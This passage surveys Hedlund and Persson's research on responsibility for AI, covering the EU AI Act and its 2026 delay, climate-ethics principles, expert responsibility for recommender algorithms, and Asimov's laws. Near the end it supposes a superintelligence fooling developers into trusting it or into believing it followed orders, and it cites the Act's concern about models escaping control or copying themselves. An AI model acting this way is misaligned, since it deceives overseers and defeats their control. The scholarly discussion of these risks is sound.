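Hedlund had also played a small part in the debate over the law. In June 2021 Lund University sent the Swedish government its response to the Commission's proposal. Johan Axhamn drafted the response, Hedlund and other members of the AI Lund network contributed, and the vice-chancellor signed it. Because it is an institutional document, it is only indirect evidence of her own views.

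Axhamn and colleagues supported the proposal's basic approach, which imposed stricter rules on riskier uses of AI. But they thought its definition of AI had almost no limits, and wanted to add autonomy as a criterion. They asked the EU to consider banning more uses that seriously threaten fundamental rights, and questioned whether a ban on "subliminal" influence would stop well-timed messages that people can plainly see. They wanted more penalties common to all member states and stronger rules on traceability, so that investigators could find where an error arose. They also asked for an article stating that the law would not affect the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.

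The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its definition of AI refers to autonomy, and it leaves the GDPR unaffected. The Act prohibits more practices than the Commission had proposed, including manipulative techniques that are not subliminal. Member states still set many of the detailed rules on penalties. Other organisations had made requests similar to Lund's, so the changes are not evidence that Lund influenced the law.

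The largest addition concerns *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to those companies, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce risks to society at large, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

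The Act's rules on general-purpose AI models fit the position principle well. A model's provider can find out how the model learned, while a company that builds a recruitment service on it cannot easily do so. The rules also make Hedlund's finding on AGI partly out of date, because lawmakers brought back part of a subject that the Commission had left out of its proposal. The Act does not regulate AGI by name, but its preamble mentions the risk that people could lose control of models that do not follow human intentions, and the possibility that models could copy themselves.

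Her question about who chooses the values remains open. The Act turns the broad aims of safety and fundamental rights into requirements for high-risk systems, and a system is presumed to comply if its provider follows the relevant European technical standards. Committees of specialists write those standards, so they decide much of what the requirements mean in practice. However, public bodies must assess how certain high-risk systems may affect people's rights before using them. This duty covers a system's use as well as its design, so it answers part of Hedlund's complaint about a narrowly technical approach.

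### The 2026 postponement

Most of the duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. In July 2026, less than a week before many of these duties were due to apply, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select applicants, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

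The reasons for the change support Hedlund's account of competition, though not completely. The European Commission's explanatory memorandum linked the amendment to a programme to strengthen Europe's competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens, while promising to maintain the highest standard in promoting its values. Hedlund had found the same combination in the earlier documents. But the amendment also banned AI practices that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and it left much of the Act in place. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned organisations against treating the amendment as a broad pause.

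According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, members of the European Parliament gave a more practical reason for the delay, which was to have the guidance and technical standards ready before companies had to comply. The delay also gives the specialists who write the standards more time to settle questions that Hedlund wanted the public to help decide.

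## Arguments with Erik Persson about who should guide AI

Lund University lists two papers by Hedlund and Persson on who should guide AI. *The future of AI in our hands?*, published online in 2021, is about individuals. *Expert responsibility in AI development*, published online in 2022 and in print in 2024, is about the people who build the technology. The two contributed equally to the ideas in both papers. Persson supplied the ethical theory and wrote most of the first paper, while Hedlund supplied the political and social science and wrote most of the second.

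### Five principles from climate ethics

Philosophers have long argued about who should cut greenhouse gas emissions and who should pay for adapting to a warmer climate. Persson and Hedlund took five principles from that debate and asked what each would imply for AI, without judging which principle is right. They included individuals, companies and states in a single scheme. They doubted that a company can be responsible in the deep sense that a person can, but thought it practical to treat companies as if they could be.

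Suppose a police force uses a face recognition program that often mistakes dark-skinned residents for suspects. Under *effectiveness*, the job of guiding such technology goes to whoever will do it best, probably the company or the police authority. *Ability*, which covers knowledge, money and power, leads to the same answer.

*Desert* normally depends on what someone has already done, as when polluters pay for cleaning up. Persson and Hedlund adapted it to the future by counting the risks and possible benefits that people create. The company would then have more responsibility than the residents even before any wrongful arrest.

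*Equality* can mean giving everyone the same share of responsibility, which is unrealistic when a resident and a software company differ so much in knowledge and money. It can also mean dividing responsibility in whatever way spreads the risks and benefits of AI more equally. Persson and Hedlund expected that this would also require involving a wider range of people, who would bring more perspectives to the decisions.

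They defined *need* as vulnerability to the effects of AI, so in this example the residents whom the program misidentifies have the greatest need. In climate ethics, need usually counts as an excuse, and many philosophers hold that poor countries should pay less or nothing. Persson and Hedlund thought the same excuse could do harm when applied to AI.

### Why responsibility needs influence

Their main result is that anyone who gives a person responsibility for something must also accept that the person has enough influence over it. They give the example of an association that makes its board responsible for the finances but forbids it to make financial decisions, which would be both unfair to the board and irrational.

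Distributing responsibility therefore also distributes power. A poor country excused from paying for emission cuts keeps its money. Residents with no responsibility for how the police use AI save some time and trouble, but the police and the company gain an excuse not to consult them. Giving vulnerable people more responsibility could strengthen their claim to be heard.

Nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do, and most residents know little about face recognition, but their ability can grow. Persson and Hedlund argued that if there are good moral reasons for a group to have more responsibility, everyone else has a duty to help that group acquire the means to take it on. They also drew attention to the part governments should play.

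This seems to conflict with Hedlund's earlier argument about epigenetics, where she wanted to relieve disadvantaged people of responsibility. The two positions are compatible if they concern different kinds of responsibility. A tenant who has to protect her own health from a factory's pollution carries a burden without gaining any say over the factory, while people who share responsibility for guiding AI are supposed to get a say in it.

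Giving residents responsibility may not give them influence in practice. A company could welcome the idea that residents share the responsibility, ignore what they say, and later blame them for not objecting loudly enough. Persson and Hedlund expected that assigning responsibility would put pressure on others to concede influence, but that is a political prediction that does not follow from the ethics. A city could also give residents influence more directly, through a vote or a right to be consulted, without imposing any duty on them, much as citizens in most democracies may vote but do not have to.

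Three of the five principles (effectiveness, desert and ability) give most of the responsibility to companies, states and people who are already influential. The second paper is about technical experts, who are prominent among those people.

### Why experts have a special responsibility

Hedlund and Persson started with the goal, and since people in the future may not share today's values, they thought the best thing the present generation can do is leave its successors able to choose their own. That requires *safety*, which they defined as the survival of humans and other sentient biological life, and *democracy*, meaning that all citizens have the same rights and a real say in decisions that concern everyone. They acknowledged that peace, justice and wellbeing were also obvious candidates, but gave priority to safety and democracy because these let later generations decide about the rest.

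Hedlund and Persson then asked who can bring such a future about. Among those with influence over AI, they looked for *capacity*, the ability to change the outcome, and *position*, being in the best place to do it. If a cyclist falls in the street, the nearest passer-by has the position and a doctor across the road has the capacity. AI experts often have both, because they understand the technology and build it or advise governments on it.

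They then drew on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who holds that scientists are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of being wrong. Before scientists tell a government whether face masks stop a virus, they should consider what would happen if they were wrong in either direction. The worse the consequences of an error, the more certain they should be before they speak. Douglas gives scientists this task because somebody has to weigh these consequences and they are best able to.

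Hedlund and Persson extended the argument to developers, engineers and other AI experts who are not scientists, because they also have specialised knowledge that outsiders cannot easily acquire.

Douglas's argument was harder to extend to technology that works as intended, because it concerns errors and here there are none. Hedlund and Persson therefore turned to recklessness and negligence. A reckless person knows that an action exposes others to an unjustified risk and does it anyway. Speeding to get an injured passenger to hospital may be justified, but speeding for fun is reckless. A negligent person is unaware of the risk but should have known about it. An engineer who launches a video feed after seeing that it promotes dangerous diets to teenagers is reckless, and one who never thought to check may be negligent.

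Hedlund and Persson concluded that experts should avoid both, and that their knowledge makes them more responsible than other people for side effects they could foresee. But this argument gives experts extra responsibility only within their field. A virologist who advises on masks is dealing with viruses, but a programmer whose code damages public debate has caused harm in a field that political scientists probably understand better. Hedlund and Persson's answer was that AI experts should gain a general understanding of the society in which their systems will operate. That is reasonable, but the knowledge experts already have cannot fully justify a duty to learn more.

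### From one programmer to a profession

Hedlund and Persson's main example is the recommender algorithm, which selects the posts or search results that a user will probably want. Someone who distrusts vaccines and searches for "vaccination" may get pages that argue against it. These results suit the user but may be bad for public health. Social media companies use such algorithms to keep people on their platforms so that they can sell advertisements. Hedlund and Persson argued that, as a side effect, people rarely meet opposing views, become less tolerant of them and lose the common ground that democratic debate needs.

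They cited a computer model of how opinions spread as evidence that such algorithms divide opinion. A model can show that the effect is possible, but not how strong it is on a real platform. The moral argument does not depend on the effect's strength, since it would apply to any serious side effect that experts could foresee.

The programmer who writes the algorithm is plainly responsible for its direct effect of making users stay longer. The effect on democracy is less direct. She may be a freelancer who wrote one piece of the code on a manager's instructions, for a company that has to satisfy customers and shareholders. She could try to learn more about the consequences, but one person can hardly be expected to foresee how the whole system will affect a country's politics.

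This is the *problem of many hands*, in which a group as a whole seems responsible for an outcome but no single member meets the conditions for responsibility. If no member is held responsible, nobody needs to feel responsible beforehand, and nobody prevents the harm.

Hedlund and Persson therefore considered whether the group itself could be responsible. A group has no mind of its own, but its members can share an aim that they can only achieve together. States and companies also have rules that determine what counts as the group's decision. Professions are a promising case because people choose to join them and accept their standards in return for rights that outsiders lack. Hedlund and Persson tentatively treated AI experts as a profession, and counted as its knowledge everything the members would know if they all shared what they knew. They thought a profession with that knowledge could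 probably foresee the harm to democracy, and so has a responsibility to avoid it.

The word "tentatively" matters because nobody needs a licence to write a recommender algorithm, and no professional body can stop a person from writing one. Nurses, whom one of their sources discusses, generally need a licence and can lose it. The pooled knowledge is also hypothetical, since many AI experts work for rival companies that keep their findings secret. Hedlund and Persson pointed out that the number of experts was growing fast, which adds to what the group knows but doesn't make that knowledge easier to share. By their own criteria, a company looks like a better candidate than the profession, because it has managers, decision procedures and access to the data.

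Hedlund and Persson cite *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, in which Orr and Davis (2020) found that practitioners spread responsibility across complex networks of people and technology. Orr and Davis concluded that AI ethics is not the responsibility of any single player, and that the groups involved need guidance and oversight at every stage from conception to use. Their work supports the move from individuals to collectives, but to a much wider collective than technical experts.

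### Checking what experts could foresee

If experts are responsible only for what they could foresee, outsiders need a way to tell what the experts could have foreseen. But people without expertise cannot easily judge those who have it, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls the novice/expert problem. An expert could escape responsibility just by saying that nobody could have known.

Hedlund and Persson found this unsatisfactory. They suspected that experts often miss side effects because companies treat anything that does not affect profits as somebody else's concern. They propose that experts have a duty to make a reasonable effort to discover how their work affects safety and democracy, even when neither the law nor a manager requires it. Experts who make no such effort could not then use ignorance as an excuse.

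This doesn't fully solve the problem, because an outsider now has to judge whether the effort was reasonable. But that is easier to judge, because a company can show which tests it ran and who saw the results, and outside experts can examine them.

The duty also requires less of some experts than of others. For *Elusive technologies, elusive responsibilities* (2023), Burema, Jacobs and Rozborski held focus groups with 21 respondents to study how researchers at a German cluster for basic AI research saw their responsibility. They chose basic research because its consequences are more uncertain than those of other AI work. Hedlund and Persson count such researchers as AI experts, but a mathematician working on learning theory can foresee far less about the effects of their work than an engineer who adjusts a feed that millions of people use.

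### Twitter and Frances Haugen

Hedlund and Persson illustrated the argument with two events from the time of writing. Twitter had commissioned a study of whether its algorithm favoured one side in politics. The researchers analysed millions of tweets and compared timelines arranged by the algorithm with timelines that showed the newest tweets first. The algorithm gave political content more visibility and amplified the political right more than the left. The cause was unclear, but the parties' different ways of using Twitter may have explained part of it.

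Hedlund and Persson praised Twitter for investigating a possible harm and publishing an unwelcome result. They saw this as a hopeful example of forward-looking responsibility in practice. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off nearly all of the team that worked on the ethics of its algorithms, including its director, Rumman Chowdhury, who had presented the findings. The team could take this responsibility only as long as the company's owner allowed it, which is another reason to look at companies as well as experts.

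The other case was Frances Haugen, a computer scientist and former product manager at Facebook. In autumn 2021, Haugen told the US Senate and the European Parliament that Facebook's leaders knew its algorithms amplified division and harmed children, and that they had misled the public about it. Facebook disputed this account. Hedlund and Persson noted that testimony is not proof and used the case only as an illustration. In their view, Haugen took forward-looking responsibility by speaking out, and leaders who hid what they knew would have even greater responsibility than other experts.

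Hedlund and Persson counted Facebook's leaders as AI experts, which doesn't quite fit their definition. An executive may have the power to withdraw an algorithm without being able to write one. If so, the executive's responsibility comes from authority over the company, not from technical knowledge.

Haugen's case also raises the question of when society can expect experts to risk their income by defying an employer. Hedlund and Persson said this was beyond the aim of their paper. Yet they also wanted experts to consider harmful side effects when their managers had not asked them to, and the difficult cases are those in which the managers object. Their earlier paper offers a partial answer, that the importance of guiding AI has to be balanced against the burden on the individual. It would be easier to expect experts to speak out if the law protected their jobs.

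### More responsibility, more power

The objection that most concerned Hedlund and Persson comes from their own work. If responsibility requires influence, giving experts more responsibility seems to mean giving more influence to people who already have a great deal. They saw this danger in ethics by design, and did not want programmers to choose the values, individually or as a profession.

Hedlund and Persson answered that being able to make a difference does not give anyone the right to decide which difference to make. They argued that experts should above all be as informative as they can, explaining how a system works and warning about possible side effects, to help politicians and the public put the issue on the agenda and decide for themselves.

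This answer works better if influence has to match the task. An engineer with a duty to investigate and warn needs access to data and the freedom to publish, but not the power to decide what the company or the country does next. Giving her more responsibility of this kind could even reduce the power experts have over everyone else, because much of that power depends on other people not knowing what the experts know.

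But information is not neutral either. Hedlund's thesis had shown how Swedish medical experts gained influence by defining the problems that politicians then tried to solve. AI experts could do the same by choosing which side effects to report, and they may overlook harms that have no technical solution. Hedlund and Persson recognised that any presentation of facts involves a choice. They wanted many different groups to take part in decisions about AI, but did not explain how those groups would correct a one-sided warning.

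Hedlund returned to the matter in an online talk in June 2024, which Chalmers' *AI Ethics* (2024) announced. The title was a question about whether forward-looking expert responsibility was "necessary but democratically undesirable". The talk addressed the dilemma that the need for expert knowledge may compromise democratic values.

### What experts think about their own responsibility

In their 2025 interview study, Hedlund and Persson asked experts for their own views on how to distribute forward-looking responsibility for making the development of AI safe and democratic. They used the word "expert" more broadly than before, interviewing people with some influence over that development at research institutions, private companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and non-governmental organisations.

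The respondents differed about how to distribute responsibility, but influence emerged as an important basis for doing so, which agrees with the theoretical papers. All the respondents had some influence themselves, and they did not use this argument only to assign responsibility to others. However, people who are affected by AI but have no say in it might have put more weight on who profits or who caused the problem.

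Several respondents thought of responsibility in terms of the concrete measures it would involve. Persson and Hedlund had conceded in their paper on individuals that "guiding AI in a desirable direction" is very abstract, and that assigning responsibility effectively may require more specific goals. For example, an official can act much more easily on a duty to publish test results than on a general duty to protect democracy.

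In a larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. The experts gave similarly high ratings to those who govern AI, and expected regulation to complement or enforce what developers do. They disagreed more about who was moderately responsible.

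These ratings fit Hedlund and Persson's view that capacity and position matter. The experts also clearly distinguished being exposed to harm from being obliged to reduce it. Persson and Hedlund had questioned this distinction because people who are merely exposed to harm may end up with no influence over it, though the distinction is sensible if responsibility is only a burden.

### Asimov's laws for developers

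In 2024 Hedlund and Persson published two pieces on the Laws of Robotics, which the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov introduced in a 1942 story. Under these laws, a robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and protect itself unless that would break either of the first two. Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law", which ranks above the rest and forbids harm to humanity.

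The first law's demands conflict when a robot can save some people only by injuring someone else. The trolley problem is one such case, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley from a group towards a single victim. In *The Trolley Problem and Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics* (2024), Hedlund and Persson discuss four solutions that Asimov used explicitly or implicitly. They conclude that all four would work, though with different consequences for other dilemmas, and that the trolley problem is no reason to give up the law. They also recommend dropping what they call its active clause.

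In *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics?*, Hedlund and Persson (2024) keep both clauses but apply them to developers, because robots do not understand what they are doing. Developers must "see to it" that an algorithm does not harm people, a rule that gives them forward-looking responsibility.

Hedlund and Persson test the rules on the recommender algorithm again. If damage to democracy harms humanity, the Zeroth Law requires developers to prevent the algorithm from giving people different pictures of the world. They still allow algorithms to adapt to users in ways that do not damage democracy, because giving everyone the same results for the same search would make a search for the nearest pharmacy useless. They also revise two of the laws. The algorithm should obey only authorised people, which excludes hackers, and it should protect itself in the form its developer intended.

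The laws still leave developers to judge what harms humanity, which gives them the kind of power that Hedlund and Persson wanted to keep from them. A developer who sincerely believes that a political movement threatens democracy could use the Zeroth Law to hide the movement's posts.

Finally, they imagine three kinds of *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every area. If it doesn't understand its actions, the developer's duty is the same in principle but enormous in practice. If it can act as though it understands, it may fool the developer into trusting it with decisions or believing that it has followed orders. If it is conscious, it could bear responsibility itself, but it might have developed too fast for anyone to foresee what it would do.

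Hedlund and Persson conclude that the laws would not be enough in the third case, and perhaps not in the second. They suggest adding a precautionary principle, which would limit or ban some applications in advance, though they admit that the risks of systems that keep learning are hard to anticipate. Sharing responsibility with the machine would bring back the problem of many hands, and one participant would be far more intelligent than the others and might deceive them. They therefore want researchers to solve *value alignment*, the problem of making an AI system's goals match human values, before a superintelligence exists.
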